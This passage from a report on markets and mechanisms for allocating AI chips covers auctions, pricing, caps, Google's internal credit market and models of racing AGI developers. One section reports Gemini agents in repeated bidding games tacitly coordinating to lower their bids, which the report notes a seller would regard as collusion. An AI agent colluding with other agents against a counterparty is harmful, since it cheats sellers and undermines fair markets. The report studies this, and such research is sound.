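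VCG auctions with packages are also vulnerable to collusion. With 10 GPUs, the VCG auction picks B and C. Without B's bid, the best total would be A's 18. C's share of the winning total is 14, so B pays the difference of 4, and C pays 4 for the same reason. The provider collects 8 for chips that A would have bought for 18. If B and C secretly agreed to bid 18 each, both would pay nothing.

*Proportional-share bidding* doesn't require anyone to solve such a problem. Each user divides a fixed budget among the machines and gets a share of each machine equal to its share of the total bids on it. Suppose two developers have equal budgets, one values all the GPUs at 8 and all the TPUs at 2, and the other has the opposite values. In equilibrium, each bids 80 percent of its budget on its preferred type and gets 80 percent of those chips, plus 20 percent of the others. The total value is 13.6, compared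 with 16 if each developer got all the chips of its preferred type.

Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, prove that an equilibrium exists if every machine has at least two users who want it. If only one user wants a machine, that user can always gain by bidding slightly less, so never settles on a bid. When users have equal budgets, the guaranteed share of the best total value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of users. In the paper's simulations, however, users reached at least 90 percent of the best total, regardless of how many there were.

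Under this system, developers don't have to report what their jobs are worth, but one with ten times another's money can take most of the chips even if the other would produce more with them. A company can avoid this internally by giving out equal budgets of credits, but rival developers will have unequal amounts of cash.

### Markets that clear in advance

An auction for one batch of chips does not specify how to reallocate them if demand changes an hour later. The provider in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* updates its plan every 15 minutes. It forecasts demand for the next four hours, decides how many copies of each model to keep loaded, and posts a price for work that can wait up to two hours. Interactive requests run first, and the waiting jobs fill the remaining capacity.

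The spot price is midway between the interactive price and the lowest cost of running the job at any time before its deadline, where that cost includes the value of other work the job displaces. Buyers therefore pay less if they can wait. On a busy day in the model, the highest spot price is 78 percent of the interactive price for jobs due within 15 minutes, 68 percent for jobs due within an hour, and 53 percent for jobs due within four hours.

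In a simulated week, this method raised the provider's profit by 7.4 percent compared with a fixed half-price discount, and buyers of spot work gained too. On ordinary days the profit gain was only 2.5 percent. Most of the weekly gain came from two emergencies: a doubling of demand for one model and a temporary cut in power. Changing prices alone didn't help when demand doubled, because the interactive service needed more chips.

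The provider needs good forecasts, and the model assumes that buyers don't delay their jobs to get a lower price. The rule also maximises the provider's profit. If the interactive price is 10 and C is 2, the provider charges 6. A provider selling on a competitive exchange would ask 2, so the other 4 comes from market power.

Liu (2026), in *Locational Pricing for Generative-AI Services via Token-Flow Market Clearing*, models a market with many data centres. A central operator takes the demand in each region and finds the cheapest way to serve it, subject to the chips at each site, the capacity of network links and limits on delay. The calculation also produces a price for each type of work in each place:

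price = energy cost where the job runs + scarcity charge for chips there + cost of sending the data + congestion charge on the links used.

Generating images in Seattle, for example, costs $41.47 per million tokens, of which $26.00 is energy and $15.47 is the scarcity charge. When the operator limits chatbot replies to short distances, the price in Silicon Valley rises by 117 percent, because cheaper sites further east can no longer serve that region.

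The payments nearly balance. In one case with five data centres, users pay $139,446 an hour, chip owners receive $137,613, network owners receive $1,784, and about $50 is left over. Liu uses rough assumptions about chips and workloads, so the prices themselves mean little.

In the model, demand and costs are known and the operator must serve every request. The model doesn't account for chip owners misreporting their capacity, but its results show why they might. As demand grows from 35 to 40 times its base level, the average price of image generation more than doubles, from $41.90 to $89.20. An owner that underreported its chips when demand was that high could sell the ones it did report at a much higher price.

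Electricity markets have long dealt with both problems. In a day-ahead market, power producers submit offers and buyers submit bids for each hour of the next day. An operator finds the cheapest schedule that the network can carry and sets prices from it. The next day, everyone pays or receives the current price for any difference between the schedule and what they produced or used.

The same two steps would give chip users a reason to release capacity. Suppose a developer buys 100 chip-hours for tomorrow at $5 each and then needs only 80. If the price has risen to $7, the developer can sell back the other 20 for $140. Under a take-or-pay contract that forbids subletting, it would have no reason to give them up.

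The comparison with electricity has limits because a megawatt-hour is the same product whoever generates it, while a training run may need thousands of identical chips on one network. A run may also last for weeks, so buying its chips one day at a time would be risky. Developers would still need longer contracts, with a day-ahead market for adjustments. Futures contracts, which fix the price of a later purchase, could protect developers from price changes but wouldn't by themselves assign jobs to chips. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May 2026 that the exchange companies ICE and CME both planned GPU futures.

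### Caps and schedules without payments

An operator can also limit use directly. On the shared pool, it could give A and B permits for 3 units each. Each would earn 18, with no toll to collect or refund. If developers can trade permits, their individual limits can adjust when their needs differ. In a month when B has nothing to run, A earns 27 with its own 3 permits and 36 with all 6, so it would pay up to 9 for B's 3.

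But the total number of permits may be wrong if demand changes after the operator sets it. The table shows what the pool produces if the operator sets either a toll of 3 or a cap of 6 units, and an uncongested unit then turns out to be worth 6, 12 or 18.

| Value of an uncongested unit | Best possible | No rule | Toll of 3 | Cap of 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
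| 18 | 81 | 72 | 80 | 72 |

Neither rule helps in the quiet month. The toll reduces use too much, and the cap has no effect because the developers run only 4 units anyway. In the busy month, the toll works almost perfectly, while the cap cuts load so much that the pool does no better than with no rule. A toll is safer for this pool, but a cap would be safer if a slight overload could make the whole system fail.

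Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for inference. Their aims are to reduce emissions and help small companies compete, and the system doesn't target queues. A regulator would give each company free allowances for the power it uses, according to the formula

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computation the company performs, the benchmark is a standard for power per computation, and the regulator can adjust the assistance factor to reward clean energy or penalise violations. Suppose a company's output is 100 and its benchmark and assistance factor are both 1, so it receives 100 allowances. If it needs 0.8 units of power per computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20 or save them for later years. If it needs 1.2 units, it has to buy 20 more or run less. Training is exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping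 it would harm research.

In one model, a company chooses an amount of computation x to maximise −1/xᵏ − ax, where a is the cost of computation and k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. If the company can also buy and sell allowances at a price b, the best amount falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, it falls from 1 to 0.5.

The allowance doesn't appear in that formula, so the whole reduction comes from the price b. The model takes this price as given and doesn't show whether companies' purchases and sales would balance. A company can also earn more allowances by expanding, because allowances rise with output. The proposal would reward companies for using less power per computation, but it might do little to stop them from crowding a pool. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge other objections, including compliance costs for small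 firms and the fear that limits would weaken a country's position in AI.

Universities and companies often want to share chips among their own teams without charging them, though Google uses prices in the internal market that *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes. Without prices, if the operator asks teams to rate their jobs from 1 to 10, every team has a reason to answer 10.

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, propose a rule that makes teams pay with waiting time. In their model, each of n teams receives one job per period, one server runs one job at a time, and waiting jobs may expire. The rule works like this:

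1. Each team reports how many important jobs it has waiting. A job counts as important if its value is in the top 1/n for that team.
2. The operator picks at random among the teams that report at least one, and the chosen team runs its best job.
3. The operator simulates the future with the team's actual report and with a typical honest one. The difference is the harm or benefit to each other team, and the operator records it in a virtual account.
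4. A team that has done too much harm to any other team has to report zero for a while.

A team that always says its jobs are important soon has to sit out, while an honest team rarely does because its busy and quiet periods roughly cancel out.

Lin and colleagues compare each team's result with an ideal in which it runs the best 1/n of its jobs, where n is the number of teams. If jobs expire unless they run immediately, an honest team is guaranteed at least 63 percent of that ideal over a long period, and 75 percent when there are only two teams. The guaranteed share approaches 100 percent the longer jobs can wait. This holds even if all the other teams conspire against the honest team, and the operator never needs to know what any job is worth.

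The rule protects fair shares but doesn't maximise total value. Suppose one team's jobs are worth 10 or 8 with equal probability, and another's are worth 2 or 1. If jobs can wait, each team gets about half the periods and runs its better jobs, for an average value of 6 per period. Giving the first team every period would produce 9. That loss may be acceptable for university labs with equal claims to a cluster. But the rule wouldn't correct the six-chip allocation, where the whole loss comes from the less productive developer's equal share.

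### Where the rules conflict

| | Does it reach the best total? | Where does the money go? | Would developers join? | What does the organiser need to know? | How could someone abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | On a pool, if the rate is right | To the operator, unless refunded | Yes, with a fixed refund | The cost of delay to others | The operator can charge too much |
| VCG auction | Yes, with honest bids | To the seller | Yes, if the chips are unclaimed | Only the bids | Bidders can collude |
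| Advance market | Nearly, with many sellers | To chip and network owners | Yes, if they can refuse trades | Bids, costs and forecasts | Sellers can withhold chips |
| Tradable cap | If the total is right | Between developers that trade | It depends on their allowances | The right total | A large holder can hoard permits |
| Schedule without money | No, it protects equal shares | No money changes hands | Yes, if equal shares satisfy them | How many jobs are waiting | Debt limits restrict abuse |

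When developers already hold chips, the main difficulty is getting them to participate voluntarily, because a rule that moves those chips has to compensate any developer it leaves worse off. If the rule also has to get developers to reveal what chips are worth to them, the organiser may need outside money, as in the adapted VCG auction that lost 1. Applying the rule only to new capacity avoids most of this problem because nobody holds those chips yet, but it leaves existing misallocations in place until contracts expire.

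None of these rules alone solves the problem created by competition between developers. The VCG auction maximises the bidders' own payoffs, which include profits from higher prices. In the six-chip example, if the auctioneer accepts bids on every possible division of the chips, developer 1 wins all six whether demand is fairly weak (A = 15) or strong (A = 30). As with a private sale, this lowers total welfare when demand is fairly weak and raises it when demand is strong. A limit on how many chips one bidder can win would prevent this outcome even when it raises welfare.

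Developers would have good reason to want an outside body to run the rule, or at least to audit it, because the largest cloud providers own chips, rent them to developers and build competing models. A provider that ran the rule would see its rivals' bids and could use them in its own planning. It could also set a toll that its rivals pay in full but that is only an internal transfer when its own teams pay it. Many electricity markets have an independent operator that owns no power plants.

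## How large are the losses and gains that have been measured?

Google's teams compete for training accelerators in an internal market, which sets new prices for several hundred thousand of these chips about once a minute. The market covers a double-digit percentage of the company's AI chips and has thousands of users a day. *Quota Marketplace* explains how it works and reports what it achieved.

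### Google's internal market for training chips

Google traditionally divides accelerators into fixed pools, one for each business unit. Planners assign the chips every three or six months, and a team that needs more in between has to negotiate for them. In the market, teams pay with *credits*. Administrators in each business unit give every team an income of credits, and company-level administrators give each unit a *market weight*, which sets its total purchasing power. If a unit with weight W hands out C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in a company-wide currency. A unit that doubles its teams' incomes therefore halves the value of each credit and gains no chips.

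Engineers submit jobs to their team's queue, and software bids for them within limits that the team can adjust, such as a maximum price for a job. To keep prices steady, a team can bid only what it could go on paying for the next two hours. At price p, a team that wants d chips and bids b credits gets

min(d, b/p)

chips, which is either what it wants or what it can afford, whichever is less. The system looks for the price at which these amounts add up to the supply. In an invented example, three teams compete first for 100 chips and then for 55:

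| Team | Chips wanted | Credits bid | Gets when supply is 100 (price 2) | Gets when supply is 55 (price 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 80 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Speech | 20 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Robotics | 50 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

If Google takes back 45 chips to handle a surge in users' requests, the price doubles and every team gives up some chips, so nobody has to choose which team should lose chips.

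Some business units also own chips, and their teams pay less. Suppose a unit owns 30 chips and buys 10 more at a market price of 8 credits each. It pays 80 credits for 40 chips, so it charges its teams 2 credits per chip. This brings back part of the problem with fixed pools, because those teams may run work worth 2 credits on chips that another unit would pay 8 credits for.

### Why chip-hour quotas fall short

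Google could instead have given each team a quota of chip-hours to use whenever it liked. An earlier academic system called Karma works roughly this way and gives priority to whoever has used the least so far. *Quota Marketplace* shows how such quotas fail when work varies in value.

Suppose two teams share two chips for two days. Each chip is worth 1 to the first team on Monday and almost nothing on Tuesday, and the reverse for the second team. Both teams ask for both chips every day. The operator sees only identical requests, so it splits the chips evenly, and each team gets a total value of about 1. If the first team had both chips on Monday and the second had both on Tuesday, each would get 2.

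Teams that plan ahead can cause a different loss. Suppose only the first team can use chips on Monday, for work worth 0.4 per chip, and both teams have work worth 1 per chip on Tuesday. Under Karma, a team that used chips on Monday would lose its priority on Tuesday. The first team therefore asks for nothing on Monday, and both chips sit idle.

Quotas can also be unfair to a team whose needs come all at once. If ten equal teams share a cluster for ten weeks and one needs it only in the first week, splitting the cluster equally each week gives that team a tenth of its fair share. With credits, it could spend its whole budget that week.

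*Quota Marketplace* proves that a market with changing prices is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other allocation would make one team better off without making another worse off. The proof assumes that all the chips are shared, that no team is large enough to affect the price, and that teams can forecast prices and their own needs. A Pareto-efficient allocation may not produce the highest total value. If two teams have the same number of credits, they may get equal shares even if one gets ten times as much value from each chip. The market would correct a misallocation like the one in the six-chip example only if administrators gave more credits to the more productive team.

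### What the market changed

The best evidence comes from comparing two Google pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same type. "Opportunistic" jobs run on whatever chips are free and have no place in the company's priorities.

| Share of chips | Fixed pool | Market |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 75% | 93% |
| Running prioritised jobs | 41.5% | about 87% |
| Running opportunistic jobs | 33.5% | about 6% |

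The market also uses chips that would otherwise sit idle. These include spare capacity held for surges in users' requests and new chips that arrive before their owner is due to receive them. Google can lend both because it can take them back within minutes. Over ten weeks, these chips raised the market's capacity by at least about 25 percent. When Google added a new type of chip, teams in the market took up each batch almost as it arrived, while chips in a fixed pool went into use much more slowly.

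However, the market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed quotas do. In about 10 percent of cases, a team wins enough chips but has to wait because they aren't free in the location it needs. In about 1 percent, the free chips don't form the connected block that a job requires. Slow scheduling wasted another 1.3 percent of capacity, and a recent redesign has recovered some of that.

The two pools may serve different kinds of teams, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It also measures how many chips were busy, which is only loosely related to the value of their work. In *FAIR-Compute*, a report on research computing in the UK, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 jobs with deadlines and invented scientific values. A schedule planned with full information used 61 percent of capacity and finished every job on time. First come, first served used 82 percent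 and halved the average wait, but finished only 341 jobs on time and lost about a third of the value. The larger share of prioritised jobs is therefore better evidence for Google's market than the rise in chip use from 75 to 93 percent.

Google's results show how much capacity fixed allocations can waste, but they provide little evidence about whether rival companies would join such a market. Google's teams share an owner and can't spend their credits on anything else, whereas rival companies would spend cash and want payment for any chips they gave up. The market also handles only training, which tolerates interruptions better than running a chatbot does.

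Rival developers would also have more reason to cheat than teams within Google. A team can bid for a huge job that is unlikely to start. The bid raises the price for everyone else but costs the team nothing, because the system charges only for chips used. Google's policies forbid teams from deliberately disrupting one another. A market for rivals would need to charge for such bids or prevent them.

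### Computing the prices for a whole company

Some jobs in Google's market need a chip in one place, while others can run anywhere. Google's production system handles this mix with a shortcut that has no guarantees. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model. In it, teams belong to business units, which belong to the company, and any level can own chips. Each unit uses its own chips before buying from the level above. Jobs that can run anywhere go only to the locations with the lowest price.

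Deng and colleagues prove that this market always has a solution, and that each team gets the same number of chips in every solution. Their algorithm starts with every team spending its whole bid. It computes the prices, reduces the budget of any team that would get more than it wants, and repeats. In the example with 100 chips, the three teams bid 220 credits, so the first price is 2.2. At that price Speech needs only 44 of its 60 credits to get its 20 chips, so its budget is cut to 44 and the price falls to 2.04. The next round lowers the price to 2.008, and further rounds bring it closer to 2.

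The simulations ran the algorithm on a single snapshot of Google's market, once for each of four chip generations. The errors shrank steadily over 200 rounds. The simulations show that the prices can be computed from real data, but they don't measure any gain in chip use or in the value of the work done on the chips. The model requires every business unit to pass on all the credits it collects. A cloud provider that rented chips to rival developers would keep a profit, so neither the proof nor the algorithm covers that case.

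### Requests that compete inside one system

Chips can also go to the wrong use within a single AI service. To answer a request, a language model first reads the prompt (*prefill*) and then writes the answer (*decode*). The speed of prefill depends mostly on how fast a chip can calculate, and the speed of decode on how fast it can read from memory. Some providers now run the two steps on separate pools of chips.

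*The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference* (Georgiou, 2026) analyses three conflicts in such a system: the two pools compete for chips, requests compete for the least busy chips, and stored results from earlier requests compete for memory.

Georgiou analyzed the conflict between the pools mathematically but didn't test it, because each experiment kept the division of chips fixed. If each pool is optimized only to reduce its own missed deadlines, the equilibrium is the split at which one more chip would help either pool equally. Prefill then gets too few chips, because faster prefill also helps decode, which can't start until the prompt has been read. Georgiou didn't measure the resulting loss.

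The experiments, which cover the other two conflicts, used up to 24 Nvidia B200 GPUs to run models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. The software sends each request to the group of chips with the best score, based on how busy the group is and how much of the prompt it has already processed for earlier requests. This can crowd many requests onto the same chips. An index of inefficiency stayed roughly level up to 64 simultaneous requests and was rising rapidly by 128.

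Georgiou then tested a controller that spreads requests more randomly once delays grow. With the larger model under heavy load, 99 percent of answers began within 5.9 seconds instead of 28.3, but throughput fell by 36 percent. With the smaller model and five groups of decode chips, the index fell from 66.4 to 21.5, and throughput fell by 13 percent. A provider short of chips might reasonably reject either tradeoff.

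Georgiou calls the index an estimate of the price of anarchy. It divides the measured delays by an estimate of the lowest possible delays, and the constants in that estimate don't come from measurements of the hardware, so an index of 20 doesn't mean that the system performs 20 times worse than it could. The index is useful for spotting when congestion begins, but the changes in seconds and throughput are better measures of what the controller achieved.

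One operator owns the whole system and routes every request. The experiments therefore measure the losses from a short-sighted routing rule, which the operator could change. The results apply to rival developers only where those developers send requests to the same provider. Even then, the evidence is limited because the test requests were unusually uniform, with the same prompt length and only five templates.

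### Jobs that move between separately run sites

Zachariadis and colleagues also simulated two research computing sites, A and B, each with its own queue. A broker decides whether each new job stays at its home site or moves. The table gives average waits in minutes over a simulated month. In the first case, A has plenty of spare capacity and B is busy. In the second, both are busy.

| Rule for moving jobs | Wait when only B is busy | Jobs moved from A to B | Jobs moved from B to A | Wait when both are busy |
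|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 127.8 | 0 | 0 | 133.8 |
| Go wherever the job would finish first | 4.0 | 5,974 | 13,402 | 51.3 |
| Move only if the time saved is large enough | 4.7 | 1,748 | 8,316 | 58.0 |
| Same, and only if the other site has room | 9.0 | 1,748 | 8,751 | 69.6 |
| Count a time penalty for moving | 18.9 | 739 | 22,466 | 71.6 |

*(The middle columns of transfers refer to the case in which only B is busy.)*

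Sharing greatly reduces waiting even when both sites are busy, because their queues peak at different times. The rule that protects the receiving site by checking for room preserves most of that reduction. When only B is busy, it keeps 96 percent of the reduction and moves 46 percent fewer jobs. When both are busy, it keeps 78 percent and moves 70 percent fewer jobs.

In the simulations, sending every job to the fastest site usually gave the shortest average wait, so there was little sign of the harm that congestion theory suggests this rule could cause. In one exception, where both sites were busy and only B had GPUs, moving jobs only when it saved enough time cut the average wait from 1.3 minutes to 1.0. Zachariadis and colleagues suspect that unrestricted transfers hurt the receiving site's own users, but they didn't measure those users' waits separately, so the benefit of protecting them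 remains a guess.

Each figure comes from one simulated month of artificial workloads modelled on a cluster at Purdue University. The real cluster was much less crowded. When the researchers replayed the actual jobs, about a quarter of its capacity was in use and waits averaged 2 to 5 minutes under every scheduling rule they tried. Large gains from better allocation therefore depend on chips being scarce.

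The two sites have separate managers, so they resemble rival companies more than Google's teams do. But in the simulation neither site charges for its capacity or refuses a job. A developer with idle chips would want to charge rent and might turn away a competitor. The results are best read as an estimate of what two developers could gain by pooling their chips, before any bargaining over who pays.

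### Providers that choose how much computing to sell

*Test-Time Compute Games* studies companies that compete for the same customers. An AI provider can often improve an answer by using more computing power, for example by generating several answers and picking the best. Customers pay for all the tokens the model generates, so the provider also earns more. The paper illustrates the problem with two providers that charge 25 percent above cost, and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The resulting amounts are:

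| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit if chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1 wins the customer in either mode, because even its high mode is a better deal than anything provider 2 offers. Provider 1 chooses the high mode, which quadruples its profit but lowers the total from $1.15 to $0.80. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of these two totals, is 1.44.

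The paper then simulates markets using measurements from real models. In one market, nine providers each offer a small Llama or Qwen model and can generate up to 64 answers per question. In another, three providers offer small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which can think for a shorter or longer time. The questions come from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common misconceptions. Token prices are based on actual listings, but the 25 percent markup is assumed.

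In the first market, the price of anarchy on school mathematics problems was 1.19. The paper's headline figure of 19 percent comes from this ratio, but the loss is 16 percent of the best possible total. In the market for reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6 percent.

The paper also tests an auction in which providers bid a price and a quality. In the first market, the number of answers per question fell from 16 to 2. The total gain to users and providers rose by 25 percent: users gained 29 percent and providers lost 28 percent. The improvement exceeds 19 percent because the auction also sends every question to the best provider, which users don't always choose in the ordinary market. With reasoning models, the total rose by only 4 percent, but providers' profits tripled.

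These results depend heavily on what a correct answer is worth. The paper states a value of $0.008 for each percentage point of accuracy on the school problems, but its reported totals make sense only if $0.008 is the value of a fully correct answer, which would make accuracy worth a hundred times less. If users valued accuracy more, generating extra answers would more often be worth the cost. The paper reports similar patterns for other values and markups.

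Of the studies here, this one comes closest to modelling rival AI companies, but it does not limit the supply of chips, as a shortage would. If every token earns the same profit and takes the same chip time, a provider with a queue of customers gains nothing by using more tokens on one of them, because it could sell those tokens to someone else. Wasteful computing is therefore more likely when providers have spare chips. Leading developers now mostly sell reasoning models, so the 0.6 percent loss may be more relevant to them than the 16 percent loss, though a simulation with three small models is weak evidence either way.

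### Do AI agents hold back?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro model play two games against each other. The first is a Cournot game with the same payoff formula as the shared pool, except that an uncongested unit is worth 15 instead of 12. The second is proportional-share bidding for a single resource, where each agent pays its bid. The agents couldn't talk to each other. Whether they cooperated depended mainly on their instructions and on what they could see.

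| Situation | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Told to maximise their gain in this round only | Moved to the Nash equilibrium |
| Told to maximise their gain over several rounds | Changed their choices slowly, with results that depended on their first moves |
| Also told that the game wasn't zero-sum | Cooperated |
| Shown only the total of all choices | Acted erratically and didn't cooperate |
| Given very different payoffs | Mostly played their own best response |

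In one Cournot game with two equal agents, both began at the equilibrium of 5 units each. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. This raised their joint payoff from 50 to 56.25, the highest possible. When the researchers made one agent's output jump to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent cut back. Cooperation weakened near the end of the game, when little time was left for retaliation.

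Much of the agents' strategy came from their instructions. In the bidding game, they were told in the prompt that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. They were also told to signal restraint, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out such a plan without communicating, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

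Yao and colleagues say the cooperative outcome maximises social welfare, but they count only the agents' payoffs. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium they bid 0.5 each, split the resource equally and earn 0.5 each after paying their bids. If both bid 0.1, they still split it equally but earn 0.9 each. The resource produces no more value, so the agents' entire gain comes from the seller, whose revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. If developers used such agents to bid for chips, the seller would see this cooperation as collusion.

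The agents played erratically when they saw only totals, which suggests that a chip seller could make collusion harder by keeping individual bids secret. On a crowded pool, though, publishing how much each developer uses might help them all cut back, which would benefit everyone. Real companies may behave differently from these agents, which knew their own payoffs exactly and faced no competition law.

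## What changes when developers race and outsiders bear the cost?

The AI agents in that bidding game cooperated by bidding less than the resource was worth to them. Developers in a race have a reason to bid more than the chips would earn them. A developer that expects a rival to take its customers, or to beat it to an important advance, will pay extra to keep the chips from that rival.

*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) uses the term *allocative externalities* for such effects, which arise when bidders care who else gets the goods. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) gives the example of the French food company BSN, which fought Italy's Agnelli group for control of the mineral-water maker Perrier. BSN eventually proposed that Nestlé, another powerful rival, should get Perrier, because BSN's boss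 feared the Agnellis more.

### Three bidders for a block of chips

Suppose a cloud provider auctions one block of chips. Developers A and B compete closely, so each would gain 5 from winning the block and lose 5 if the other won it. User C, perhaps a drug-design company, would gain 4 and harm nobody.

| Winner | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
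| B | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If A expects B to win otherwise, winning leaves A with 5 instead of −5, so A will bid up to 10. B will do the same, and C drops out at 4. The block goes to A or B for 10, although giving it to C would produce 4 more in total. The winner gains 5 and pays 10, so A and B both end up at −5. The provider keeps the 10, much as racing raises chip owners' rents in *The Power Game*.

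A and B would both be better off if neither bid and C won. But if B doesn't bid, A can outbid C by paying a little over 4 and gain almost 1, while B still loses 5.

With only A and B present, the auction would pick the right winner for the two of them. Let g be what a developer gains by winning and l what it loses if the other wins. A wins if

g_A + l_A > g_B + l_B, which is the same as g_A − l_B > g_B − l_A.

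The second inequality compares their joint payoff when A wins with that when B wins. In the example both are 0, so it doesn't matter which of them gets the block. But the auction can still make a sale that hurts them both. If each lost 7 instead of 5 when the other won, they would bid up to 12 for a block that lowered their joint payoff by 2.

With three rivals, a developer's bid also depends on who it expects will win otherwise. Suppose a third developer, C, would gain 5 from the block. C would lose 3 if A or B won, and A and B would each lose only 1 if C won. If A and B each expect the other to win, they bid up to 10 as before, and the three developers' total payoff is −3. If they both expect C to win, each will bid only up to 6. C will bid up to 8, so it wins for slightly more than 6, and the total is 3. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that both outcomes are equilibria, so even an auctioneer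 who knew every developer's gains and losses couldn't be sure which would occur.

### Can a different auction or a private deal help?

In the original example, a VCG auction would give C the block if bidders could bid on every outcome, including those where someone else wins. A would report 5 if it wins, −5 if B wins and 0 if C wins. C would pay nothing, while A and B would pay 1 each despite getting no chips. A pays 1 because B and C would get a total of 5 without A, with B winning, but get only 4 when C wins. A would accept that charge if refusing meant that B got the block. The provider would collect only 2 instead of 10, so it has little reason to run this auction.

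The provider could earn more with threats. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, derive the auction that raises the most money when a sale affects the losing bidders. Here, the provider would tell A and B that if either refused to take part, it would sell to the other. Each would then pay up to 5 for C to get the block, and C would pay 4, so the provider would collect 14. The chips would go to the right user, but A and B would be paying only to avoid the sale the provider threatened, and the scheme works only if they believe the threat.

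A private agreement among the bidders and the provider is fragile. If C gets the block, A and B both avoid a loss whether or not they contribute, so each prefers to let the other pay. If neither pays, the provider and C can gain by bringing in A and giving it the block. The three then share 5 instead of 4, while B loses 5. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that in cases like this, some group can do better by breaking away from any agreement, even if side payments are allowed.

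Resale may not solve the problem either. In a model that Jehiel and Moldovanu describe, the final owner is the same no matter who buys first, but that outcome may be inefficient unless everyone affected can veto each sale. Such vetoes would be hard to arrange among developers and impossible to arrange for the public.

### Do more expensive chips make a race safer?

People outside the auction may be in danger if developers neglect safety to move faster, but unlike A and B, they cannot bid.

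Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing power affects this danger. In their model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety. Its chance of winning a fixed prize is its share of the total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a cost on every developer. Performance p and safety s are

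p = B·X_pᵝ and s = A·X_sᵅ·p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power spent on each, and A and B measure productivity. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ describes how much harder it is to make a better-performing model safe. The value of s gives a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means a chance of 4 in 5.

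If the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a higher price leads every developer to halve the computing power it uses for safety research and for capabilities. They then do less safety research, but their models are also less capable and therefore easier to make safe. If θ = 2, the second effect is larger and s rises by 41 percent. If θ = 0.5, the first effect is larger and s falls by 16 percent.

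A tax on chips could therefore increase the danger, and so could a toll meant only to reduce congestion. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real AI systems. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of values rather than proving them in general.

In the model, giving one developer slightly cheaper chips can make a disaster more likely. A large enough discount makes one less likely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer wants better performance only in order to win, and such a discount would leave users with one dominant supplier. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer also often increases the risk when it is only somewhat more careful than its rival.

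### What happens when each developer gets more chips?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to cause a catastrophe.

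Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources may reduce the risk because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A government deciding whether to expand or restrict developers' chip supplies would therefore need to know whether the industry is above or below that number.

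Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to earn its developer 10 or cause a catastrophe that costs every firm 20. Building it is worth −5 on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −10, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore races, although all would be better off if none did.

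The number of firms may affect the risk differently. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), players choose how far to pursue a dangerous activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Supplying chips to only a few developers could thus increase the risk in this model while reducing it in the other.

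### A regulator that arranges deals and taxes them

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies when racing developers choose to deploy a dangerous system. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares winning with losing. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which developers deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. It proposes making developers liable for damage and having the winner share the prize.

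Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that such remedies need an authority with the power to enforce them, and no government has that power worldwide. The alternative is a voluntary scheme:

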